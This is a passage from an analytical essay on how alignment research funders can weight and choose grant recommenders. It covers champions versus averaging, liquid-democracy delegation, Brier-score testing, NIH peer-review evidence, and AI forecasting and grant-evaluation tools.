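|---|---|---|
| 0.34, like the others | 4.2 | third |
| 0.50 | 4.9 | first |
| 0.80 | 7.0 | first |

Q moves ahead of P and gets funded once Cho's reliability passes about 0.39. A funder can therefore side with a lone champion for a modest reason, but it needs some reason besides the high score to think that Cho knows more about Q.

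The formula works best when both true values and errors are roughly normal. If a few proposals are worth ten times as much as the rest, it will lower the scores of some excellent ones too much. It won't lower scores enough when a few recommenders sometimes greatly overrate a proposal. Both problems are plausible in alignment research, and the scores alone can't show which is bigger.

### Harmful projects need only one supporter

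A bad alignment grant can do damage worth far more than its cost, whereas most bad venture investments lose only the investor's stake. When any one of several people can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them makes the decision and is quite likely to be wrong, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose each of six recommenders has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. The chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Manifund had 13 people in 2025 who could each make grants alone, and with that many the chance is 75%. Shared beliefs lower these figures because recommenders who hold them tend to make the same mistakes.

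Requiring more supporters reduces the danger but also blocks good but unusual projects. The last column of the table below covers a brilliant proposal that each recommender has only a 30% chance of recognising.

| Supporters needed out of six | Chance of funding the harmful project | Chance of funding the brilliant one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 88% |
| 2 | 11% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 7% |

With these numbers, asking a champion to find one other supporter looks like a good compromise, because it removes about three-quarters of the risk and keeps about two-thirds of the chance of funding the brilliant project. A veto is a cruder safeguard. If each of the champion's five colleagues has a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good project, 41% of good projects with a champion will be rejected.

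SFF's recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant, which warns other donors but doesn't block the grant. In 2025, at least two recommenders disendorsed a grant of $667,000 to the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, and at least one disendorsed $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology. SFF doesn't give the recommenders' reasons, so they may have disagreed about the grants' value rather than expected harm.

Averaging isn't a reliable safeguard either, since $108,000 of Ovelle Bio's grant also came from the mean. An average can protect against harm only if the scoring scale lets recommenders express it. If Ana thinks Q would do real damage and scores it −6, Q's average drops to 1.7. If the lowest score allowed is zero, the average is 3.7, the same as if Ana thought Q was merely useless.

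### When a champion deserves the money

A funder should first find out why the other recommenders gave a project low scores. Delegation treats a recommender who never read the proposal the same as one who found a fatal flaw in it. If Ana and Ben gave Q low scores because they don't understand the area, having them abstain raises Q's estimate to 6.0, ahead of P and R. If they read Q carefully and understood it as well as Cho did, the average is the better guide.

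Following a champion also works better when grants are small, the downside is limited, and a few successes can make up for many failures. Those conditions fit a few months' salary for an unknown researcher better than a large grant to an established organisation. Venture capitalists similarly drop the champion rule for mature companies. By that analogy, a $1.6 million grant to MIRI, which dates from 2000, would call for wider agreement. But venture capitalists drop the rule because mature companies rarely produce extreme surprises, and an old organisation can still start a new project whose value is very uncertain.

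Funding what a champion favours also works only if the champion wants what the funder wants. Malenko and colleagues find that the advantage of their champion rule disappears if partners care too much about their pet projects. A venture capital firm can eventually see whose favourites lost money, but an alignment funder often can't tell whose favourites turned out badly. It therefore has more reason to ask for a second supporter, preferably someone who doesn't know the applicant and didn't hear about the project from the champion.

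The funder can also use different rules for benefit and harm. Recommenders could score a project's possible harm separately, on a scale without a floor at zero, and the funder could average those scores to decide whether the project is acceptable. Any recommender could then fund an acceptable project from their own budget. Cho could still fund Q if Ana and Ben were indifferent to it, but not if they both had serious worries about the harm it might do.

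## Choosing whom to trust, and what happens when delegates delegate

A funder who lets Cho fund Q alone, or who values Cho's first dollar at 15 instead of 8, needs a reason to trust Cho. The funder faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem, which is how someone who can't judge a question can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence the novice might have.

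Only insiders can check many of the experts' claims, so Goldman suggests that novices watch how the experts argue with each other. If Cho rebuts every point Ana makes and Ana never answers Cho's, that is some evidence that Cho knows more. Funders on Lightcone Commons have plenty of this evidence because they can read evaluations and watch debates. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show debating skill. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a true expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. This problem matters more when recommenders win budgets by persuading funders.

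The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. A funder with six recommenders can easily do this, but the count means little if the six got their opinions from one another.

Credentials and other experts' appraisals are harder to find. No degree or licence certifies a good judge of alignment proposals. The nearest equivalent is an invitation from an organisation such as SFF or Manifund, whose staff faced the same problem when choosing whom to invite.

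Evidence about interests and biases is probably the easiest to get. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An alignment funder can find out where recommenders work, and SFF requires them to declare conflicts of interest. Comparing recommenders won't reveal a bias they all share, though, and anyone whose career depends on alignment grants has a reason to think well of alignment research.

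Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. A novice can use them because some claims are hard to judge when an expert makes them but easy to check later. Only specialists can say today whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A funder can likewise check some of a recommender's predictions, such as whether a team will finish its software. But whether the software made a catastrophe less likely may never become clear to anyone, so the funder has little track record to use when judging predictions about that.

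### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen discusses fields in which even track records are useless to outsiders. A field is a "cognitive island" if outsiders can't test whether work in it is good and it isn't linked to another field where they can. Particle physics isn't an island because, although few people can judge a physicist's paper, nuclear engineers rely on the physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the most likely islands.

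People outside alignment research can check some of its work. Engineers at AI companies use interpretability tools and safety tests, and can tell a funder whether these tools and tests work as software. They know much less about whether they reduce the risk of disaster, and theory about systems that don't exist yet has no users to ask. Alignment seems roughly to fit what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, a field that is very hard but not impossible to check.

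The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that nobody can make use of moral experts, because the people who need advice can't tell who is an expert. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice already know something. If a friend usually reaches the same conclusions as you but much faster, you have reason to trust the friend's answer in an emergency. If an adviser keeps raising objections that change your mind after careful thought, you have reason to think the adviser is a better judge than you. A funder could try this by writing down a view of each proposal before reading the recommenders' notes, then counting how often each recommender's notes led to a change that still seems right a month later.

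But these tests all rely on the donor's own judgement. A donor with a mistaken view of alignment will tend to find the wrong objections convincing and the wrong people wise. When those people agree with the donor, the donor becomes more confident and may choose the next adviser less well. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Donors who disagree can't settle the matter by turning to a common set of experts either, because they will disagree about who belongs in it. Lightcone Commons avoids that argument by letting each donor choose recommenders separately, but this doesn't help a donor get out of an echo chamber.

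Listening to everyone equally doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Nguyen describes simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which this improved people's beliefs only if the more confident people were also more often right. Without that assumption, it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. Giving equal weight to each member of a panel that somebody else picked protects a funder from its own biases but exposes it to those of whoever picked the panel.

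Levy is more pessimistic than Goldman about all five kinds of evidence. He argues that novices use them only to extend trust from people they already trust to new ones. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will also trust the credentials those institutions award. The evidence therefore doesn't help the people who most need it, those who have no idea whom to trust and those who began by trusting the wrong sources. In *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), a reply to critics, Levy denies that this makes him a radical sceptic, because he thinks people can still gain knowledge from experts.

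Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, puts more of the burden on experts, arguing that those whose success is hard to assess should have to explain themselves. By that standard, a recommender who gives scores without reasons should get little weight, however impressive their career.

There may also be less expertise than funders hope. Bach's *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* reports that experts in stock brokerage, clinical psychiatry and long-term political forecasting generally fail to outperform novices. Empirical researchers attribute this to a lack of feedback during training, and alignment grantmakers also get very little feedback.

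When feedback is plentiful, people can find the right experts without much reasoning. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) simulates this with 376 people's probability judgements about 1,200 general-knowledge claims. In each round, every simulated person took a random claim, consulted someone and then learned the truth. If the other person's probability had been closer to the truth than their own, they became slightly more likely to consult that person again, and otherwise slightly more likely to rely on themselves. Over up to 1,000 rounds, they came to consult the more accurate people more often, and this happened faster when they shared their experience. But they learned the truth after every consultation, whereas an alignment funder would have to wait years to find out whether a recommender was right, and might never find out.

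### When votes pile up on a few people

A delegate can also pass the decision to someone else. The best-studied version is liquid democracy, in which people can vote directly or give their vote to another person, who can cast it or pass it on.

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, studied it for yes/no questions that have a correct answer. Each voter is right with some probability, independently of the others, and delegates only to someone with a higher probability. The people who end up voting each have a weight equal to the number of votes they hold, including their own, and the side with more weight wins. The gain from delegation is

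gain = P(group is right with delegation) − P(group is right if everyone votes).

Kahng and colleagues wanted a rule that sometimes produces a gain and never does more than negligible harm in a large group. They proved that no local rule can guarantee both, where "local" means that each voter's choice depends only on the people they know.

This is surprising, because every delegated vote goes to a better judge. Suppose 99 donors vote on whether a research agenda deserves support. Thirty-three are well informed and right 70% of the time, and the other 66 are right 52% of the time.

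| What the 66 less informed donors do | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| Vote themselves | 95% |
| Delegate evenly, two to each of the 33 | 99% |
| Delegate to only three of the 33, 22 to each | 79% |

Both ways of delegating raise the average accuracy behind a vote from 58% to 70%. But in the last row, three people hold 69 of the 99 votes, and if two of them are wrong, the group is almost always wrong too. A donor who delegates to one of these three can't see that 21 others have done the same.

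After the German Pirate Party adopted liquid democracy software in 2010, one linguistics professor received so many delegations that, in *Der Spiegel*'s words, his "vote was like a decree" (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*).

Limiting how many votes one person can hold restores the gain. Kahng and colleagues proved this for a limit that grows more slowly than √log n, where n is the number of voters. That is very strict, since √log n is only about 3.7 for a million voters, and somebody has to enforce it. Halpern and colleagues instead allow people to delegate to anyone, including experts they have only heard of. They prove that delegation then helps in some cases and does no appreciable harm in large groups if two conditions hold:

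- The largest weight becomes a vanishing share of the votes as the group grows.
- Delegation raises average accuracy by at least some fixed amount.

These conditions hold, for example, if each voter has the same chance of delegating, below 100%, and picks a random person among those more accurate than themselves. Donors to alignment research are unlikely to choose so randomly, because in a small field a few names are much better known than the rest. Halpern and colleagues also mention a proposal by Gölz and others that would suit donors better. Each voter names several acceptable delegates, and a central planner picks one of them to keep the largest weight as small as possible.

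Spreading the votes across several delegates doesn't help if the same event misleads them all. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) analyse votes in which people delegate before public news arrives that makes some voters more reliable and others less. They show that delegating to whoever is more accurate on average can do harm in such votes.

Suppose 99 donors are each right 60% of the time, however AI develops, so a direct vote is right 98% of the time. They instead delegate to 33 specialists, with three donors to each. Each specialist is right 95% of the time if AI develops as the specialists expect, and 40% of the time if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, each specialist is right 67.5% of the time on average, more often than a donor. But the group's vote is right only 56% of the time, because the specialists tend to be wrong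 at the same time.

The safest rule that Gilbert and colleagues propose is to delegate only to people who are clearly better whatever the news turns out to be. A looser rule also allows delegates who are clearly better in one case and not much worse in the other. Both rules assume that voters already know how they compare with other people in each case, and Gilbert and colleagues leave how voters would learn this to future work. A funder therefore faces a harder version of the novice/expert problem, because the funder has to know how each recommender would do in futures that haven't happened.

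### Delegating too much

Halpern and colleagues noted in 2021 that experiments had not confirmed the theory's pessimistic predictions. But experiments by Alessandra Casella and co-authors found that people delegate too much.

This mistake is easy to make. For example, a panel of five might have one expert who is right 70% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time.

| How many of the four delegate to the expert | Chance that the panel is right |
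|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| One | 72.0% |
| Two or more | 70.0% |

One delegation helps slightly, because the log-odds rule would give the expert about twice as much weight as each of the others. A second gives the expert three of the five votes, so the other members' votes no longer affect the result. Each of the four may correctly reason that the expert knows more and delegate, but if more than one does, the panel gets worse, so they would need to coordinate to stop at one.

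Delegates also have to use the power they receive. PolicyEd reports on organisations that use blockchains and liquid democracy to make real decisions. Their members delegate only 17% of the voting power. The delegates take part in only about a third of votes, and much of the power ends up with a few "superdelegates". Smaller holders are more likely to delegate than larger ones, which makes some sense, since they have less reason to study each question.

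### How accuracy falls along a chain

In grantmaking, a donor might delegate to a fund, which delegates to a recommender, who then asks a friend. Nguyen borrows a similar example from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, in which a university dean who can't judge job candidates in an unfamiliar field relies on the department. The department's members often just count each candidate's peer-reviewed papers, which leaves the judgement to the papers' reviewers.

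Such a chain can lose accuracy because people garble what they pass on. Suppose an adviser called Dee correctly concludes that Q deserves funding. Dee's verdict then travels through several people, each of whom reduces what they heard to a yes or no and gets it backwards with probability 0.2. If the verdict is right with probability a before a link, the probability afterwards is

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a),

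where the second term covers mistakes that happen to cancel out. The verdict is right 80% of the time after one link, 68% after two and 61% after three. After k links the probability is ½ + ½ × 0.6ᵏ, which approaches a coin toss. A funder who hears the verdict after three links and treats it as 80% reliable gives it more than three times the weight it deserves under the log-odds rule. The simplest remedy is to pass on Dee's own notes with the verdict, so that the last person in the chain can read them.

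Delegating the decision itself doesn't distort the final delegate's judgement. If a donor gives money to a fund and the fund lets Dee allocate it, the grants are as good as Dee's judgement. The danger is that someone in the chain picks the wrong delegate.

An extra link can even help. Suppose good recommenders are right 80% of the time and poor ones 55%. A donor who picks a recommender directly finds a good one 60% of the time, so the decision is right 70% of the time. Alternatively, the donor can pick a fund. Good funds choose a good recommender 90% of the time, and poor funds do so 30% of the time. If the donor has a 70% chance of picking a good fund, the chance of ending up with a good recommender is

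0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72,

and the decision is right 73% of the time. With these numbers, the longer chain is better whenever the donor is more likely than not to pick a good fund. It does make it harder to say who is responsible for a bad grant. And if Nguyen is right about echo chambers, a donor with poor judgement will probably pick a fund with similar judgement, which will pick a similar recommender.

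### Two chains that end at the same adviser

Suppose Ana and Ben both recommend a proposal, and the funder doesn't know that they both got their opinion from Dee. The funder would then count Dee's opinion twice.

Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. The evidence from Ana and Ben together multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by

[P(Ana says yes | good) / P(Ana says yes | bad)] × [P(Ben says yes | Ana says yes, good) / P(Ben says yes | Ana says yes, bad)].

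If Ben is as likely to agree with Ana when the proposal is bad as when it is good, the second ratio is 1 and Ben's opinion adds nothing. This is true even if Ben agrees with Ana only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for good and bad proposals.

Say half of all proposals are good, and Dee says yes to 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Ana repeats Dee's answer. Whenever Ben judges alone, Ben is as accurate as Dee.

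| How Ben reached a yes | Ben's ratio | Chance that the proposal is good |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Dee | 1 | 80% |
| Repeats Dee half the time, otherwise judges alone | 1.5 | 86% |
| Judged alone | 4 | 94% |

A funder who mistakes the first row for the last will think the chance of a bad proposal is 6% when it is 20%.

The same mistake could change the result in the running example. If Ana and Ben based their scores for all three proposals on Dee's views, the funder should count them roughly as one person. That gives Cho half the weight and puts Q first, so the funder would fund Q instead of P. Double counting can also happen with money. A donor who splits a budget between two funds to spread the risk hasn't spread it if both funds let Dee decide.

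The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. Goldman's view seems safer for alignment, where many recommenders know each other.

Not all dependence is bad. If Ben hears Dee's reasons, looks for flaws that Dee missed and agrees only after finding none, Ben's agreement adds evidence, because Ben might have caught a mistake. Levy points out that scientists constantly rely on one another, and that it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when they do so too much. A funder without that knowledge can still ask each recommender whom they consulted and what they thought before that. If Ana and Ben both name Dee, the funder can ask Dee directly.

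## Testing recommenders on questions that resolve soon

A funder can build the sort of track record that Goldman values by asking recommenders whether certain events will happen within months, scoring their answers, and weighting the recommenders by their scores. Cooke's calibration questions test experts in much the same way on quantities in their field, but a research funder can ask about the proposals themselves.

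### Five questions about one proposal

Suppose Q is a plan to build a tool that detects when a language model is lying. Before the funder decides, Ana and Cho each answer five yes-or-no questions by giving the probability of a yes.

| Question | Ana | Cho | Answer | Ana's squared error | Cho's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the team release working code within four months? | 70% | 90% | yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
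| Will an outside team replicate the main result within eight months? | 50% | 80% | yes | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Will the tool catch 80% of planted lies in a model released after the grant? | 30% | 70% | yes | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Will one of three named AI companies confirm within nine months that it uses the tool? | 10% | 40% | no | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Will a major AI conference accept a paper on the tool within nine months? | 60% | 50% | yes | 0.16 | 0.25 |

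The Brier score is the average squared error,

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. Ana gets 0.20 and Cho gets 0.11, while somebody who said 50% every time would get 0.25.

The score also gives recommenders a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of

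q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q.

These scores arrive too late to help with Q, but the funder can use them in the next round. One simple rule is to make each weight proportional to 1/B. If Ben had given the same answers as Ana, Cho would get 48% of the weight and the others 26% each. If the next proposals get scores like those for P, Q and R, that weight is enough to put Cho's favourite first. But if the tool had failed on the newer model, Ana's score would have been 0.12 and Cho's 0.19. Cho's weight would then be 24%, and Cho's favourite would get no funding.

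Five questions are too few. If the gap between Ana and Cho stayed this large, it would be twice its standard error after about 25 independent questions. A gap of 0.02 would need about 500. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) change with each round, so a score would often be useful only if funders shared it with one another.

Questions about a proposal may also have no meaningful answer if it isn't funded. Equal weighting would have left Q without money, and probably all five questions without a meaningful answer. A funder that scores only the projects it pays for never finds out whether Cho was right about the ones Ana and Ben blocked. It could instead ask recommenders about projects that other funders have just paid for, or about the field in general, such as whether any large AI company will publish a test for lying by next summer. Those questions resolve whatever the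 funder does, but they test recommenders' judgment of proposals less directly.

Some recommenders can also influence the answers. If Cho introduces Q's team to a friend at one of the three companies, the fourth question is more likely to resolve as yes. The introduction may be good for the project, but a yes that results from it is little evidence of Cho's foresight.

### Whether near-term skill carries over

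The method assumes that people who are good at near-term questions are also good at judging long-run value. Suppose the test has reliability p, and true skill at near-term questions has correlation c with true skill at judging long-run value. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test should then, on average, be c√p standard deviations above average at judging long-run value. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.3, that is only 0.21. The funder can raise p by asking more questions, but that doesn't change c, which nobody has measured for alignment grants.

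The closest evidence comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those fields, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with proven forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing the most accurate group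 would have.

Experts and superforecasters tied overall, but experts did better on four questions about AI progress, a difference an alignment funder would care about. On average, experts gave a probability of 24.6% to what happened, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. For example, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. This is only limited evidence in favour of specialists, because progress was faster than expected on all four questions, so anyone who simply expected fast progress would have done well on all of them.

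The institute also tested whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their forecasts of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy would therefore have given a funder no clear reason to side with either the worried or the unworried participants.

This result doesn't show that accurate forecasters are no better at judging long-run risks, because nobody yet knows what will happen by 2100. The short-run questions may also have been a poor test of skill. Many were about things that change slowly or unlikely events, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

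Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants in the same tournament who were most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts, but their short-run forecasts weren't especially extreme. Questions about next year can't show who is right about the next century if both sides give the same answers. Ana and Cho could give nearly the same answers to all five questions and still disagree completely about whether Q is worth funding.

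### Whether review scores predict results

Research funders have scored proposals for decades, so they have much more data on whether those scores predict anything. The most favourable evidence covers 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH ranks applications by percentile, with lower numbers for better ones. Among applicants with similar backgrounds and publication records, grants ranked about ten points worse produced 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations, so the reviewers had apparently noticed something that wasn't on the applicants' CVs.

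Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants ranked in the top 20%, because NIH now rarely funds grants ranked lower. Within that group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When they paired a grant from the more cited half with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could identify the top 20% and choose among them by lottery.

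Part of the disagreement is about which grants to include. Scores look less informative when all the proposals are good, as Erosheva and colleagues found with reviewers' agreement. The rest is mostly about how to describe the same relationship between scores and citations. Fang and colleagues' own fitted line predicts 96 more citations for a ten-point improvement in percentile score, which is a lot when the median grant gets about 128. But individual grants' citation counts typically differ from the line's prediction by about 600, because a few grants get thousands.

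Fang and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say the scores are hardly better than chance, at least for an agency that makes thousands of grants and cares about the average. (Some of the 96 citations may reflect better-ranked grants being newer, since papers now get more citations than in 1980. But the analysis of the full range compared grants from the same year and panel.) Their pessimism is justified for testing one recommender, though, because a relationship this weak would be twice its standard error only with about 500 grants.

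Neither analysis includes rejected proposals, so neither can show how well the reviewers avoided bad ones. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided this problem by having people carry out ideas regardless of what reviewers thought of them. They randomly assigned 43 ideas for research on language models to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas and an AI system wrote 24. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects.

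| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score before | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall score after | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| Correlation for "excitement" | 0.21 | −0.32 |

The AI ideas looked better as proposals but lost their lead once somebody had tried them. This should worry funders who receive proposals written with AI, although the study's system was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old.

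The human ideas may be more informative about reviewers. These ideas' average scores for novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness barely changed, so the reviewers were about right on average, but they showed little ability to tell which ideas would do well. With only 19 ideas, however, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so a moderate ability would be easy to miss.

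Si and colleagues also read the reviewers' comments. Before the projects began, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak results. Six of the AI ideas had promised studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. A recommender could catch some of these problems in advance by asking what the project would look like if the team had to cut its most expensive part.

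### Scoring AI recommenders

An AI system can answer thousands of questions, while it would be hard to get a busy person to answer 500. Epoch AI, a research group, describes one such test of AI systems, ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The test's software collects new questions every night from prediction markets and public databases. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the systems can't have seen the answers in training.

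AI forecasters have improved quickly. GPT-4.5 was once the best model on ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI probably had. It could no longer reject the hypothesis that systems from Cassi AI and xAI were as accurate as superforecasters.

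Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with human performance from two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The objection doesn't apply to FutureEval, a series of contests in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals won by 11 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. When that analysis appeared, the professionals were still ahead of the individual bots on FutureEval's leaderboard. But the 2024 and 2025 contests ended at least a year before the parity announcement, so they are a poor guide to the newest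 systems.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a problem that matters more for setting weights. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. A forecaster who copied the price would score very well while adding no information. A recommender could do the same by repeating what everyone in the field already thinks. To prevent this, a funder could give weight only for improvement on an obvious baseline, such as the average answer of the other recommenders.

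Testing an AI recommender on old grants can also mislead funders, because its training data may include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this reason for doubting several claims of superhuman forecasting.

### Predicting how experiments turn out

General forecasting is quite different from judging research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by testing whether AI could tell which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers and let it search the earlier literature. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

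On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 64.4% right. Panels of five experts got 48.9%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The gap is only seven pairs, so it's weak evidence of how far ahead the system is, but the experts showed strikingly little sign of skill. The system also got 63.6% right on unpublished ideas, which it can't have read about.

Wen and colleagues say that ordinary models, without the special training, did no better than chance, since they scored around 50%. This slightly understates the models' performance. They saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they picked the better idea both times, so guessing at random, independently each time, would have scored 25%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models with special training did as well as leading general ones, or better,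 but it covers only language research and didn't properly test the models as a way of shortlisting ideas.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful result for funders. The paper collected 2,653 records of AI experiments from nine settings and asked models to predict how much each proposed change would help. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a model put all the changes in the right order, and 0 would mean that its order was unrelated to the right one.

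| What the model could see | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the experiment only (five settings) | 0.51 |
| The same, plus earlier results from that setting | 0.77 |
| Description of the experiment only (five pretraining settings) | 0.63 |
| The same, plus earlier results from other settings only | 0.73 |

Past results mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the weakest one with past results (0.64) beat the strongest one without them (0.62). Greatly increasing a model's reasoning effort raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it past results raised it to 0.89. A funder with an AI recommender might therefore gain more from a good archive of old proposals and their outcomes than from a better model.

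Looking up similar cases isn't enough, though. One of the simpler methods in the comparison predicted that a change to the training procedure would help in one setting because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But that setting already used a similar procedure, and the change made things worse. The language model predicted this correctly without any past results. A human recommender with a great record in one part of alignment research could make the same mistake in another.

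The archive would also be much harder to build for alignment grants. Each of Wang and colleagues' records ends in a number that a computer can measure as soon as the experiment is over, such as how well a model predicts text, and collecting them still took about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. A theory of how to control systems that don't exist yet can't be scored this way, however much computing is available.

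### How funders use AI now

Funders mostly use AI to help recommenders, and people still set the weights. In 2026, SFF gave its recommenders AI suggestions for improving their notes, based on a checklist of seven features shared by the most useful past notes. It used AI in at least four other ways that year. Lightcone Commons gives recommenders a generous budget for language models and its own AI tools, and lets them decide how to use both.

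In June 2025, Manifund released Manival, software that evaluates grants. The user lists criteria, such as the team's expertise. Manival searches the web, scores the grant on each criterion, with reasons, and passes everything to a language model that writes an overall judgement. It can also imitate a particular grantmaker. Manifund warns that these imitations may not match the grantmakers' actual views, and expected Manival to be useful mainly for flagging projects worth a closer look.

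That caution seems right. One early user ran Manival on an applicant they knew and was surprised by the low score. Manival had taken off points for missing information about the team, although the application contained plenty of it. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but a funder could easily check by running the tool on applications its staff already know well.

The platform grantmaking.ai is meant to use AI to sort incoming applications and find relevant context, according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*. It also lets commenters earn influence over funding. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* says that for its first round of $1 million, the platform set aside $100,000 as budgets for the best commenters, so that people who consistently write thoughtful reviews can show their judgement in public. However, readers can judge whether a review is thoughtful on the day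 it appears, long before anyone knows whether it was right. Adding a few questions like the five about Q would let the platform later score commenters on their accuracy.

### Good at predicting papers, poor at judging importance

Even a perfect forecaster can be a bad recommender. Suppose project X has an 80% chance of leading to a published paper and would be worth 1 if it did. Project Y has a 30% chance and would be worth 10, and neither is worth anything without a paper. Ana knows both probabilities exactly but thinks the two papers would be equally valuable. Cho gives both a 50% chance but knows how much each would be worth.

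| | Expected Brier score | Favourite | Expected value of favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.185 | X | 0.8 |
| Cho | 0.25 | Y | 3.0 |

Ana gets the better score but picks a project worth about a quarter as much. If the funder used these scores as weights, it would move money towards projects recommended by the worse judge of value.

This can easily happen, because what gets a paper published differs from what makes it important. A recommender can predict publication quite well from the team's past papers and from what conferences currently accept. To judge importance, they need a view about which dangers are real and whether anyone will act on the results. Mechanistic interpretability papers can be accepted at conferences even if Buck is right that the field has been bad for AI safety.

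The NIH evidence has the same limitation. Slides on the NIH research from COSSA (2015), an American association for the social sciences, list several things the "best" project could mean: the one with the most citations, the one that leads to patents, the one that saves the most years of healthy life, or the best one that nobody else would fund. The last is closest to what V measures. NIH reviewers' scores predict citations a little. They also predict patents: a grant ranked about ten points worse led to 14% fewer later patents. But these results don't show how well the scores predict gains in health, or whether reviewers can spot good projects that would otherwise go unfunded.

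A funder can reduce the problem by choosing questions whose answers would change its mind about value. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 with the largest expected effect on their views.

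The same test works for Q. Suppose Cho values Q at 9, but would raise that to 12 if the tool worked on newer models and lower it to 2 if it didn't. Cho gives the tool a 70% chance, so the expected shift is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 points. A conference's decision might shift Cho's valuation by only 0.1 points. The funder should therefore give the question about newer models far more weight in the score, or drop the question about the conference's decision.

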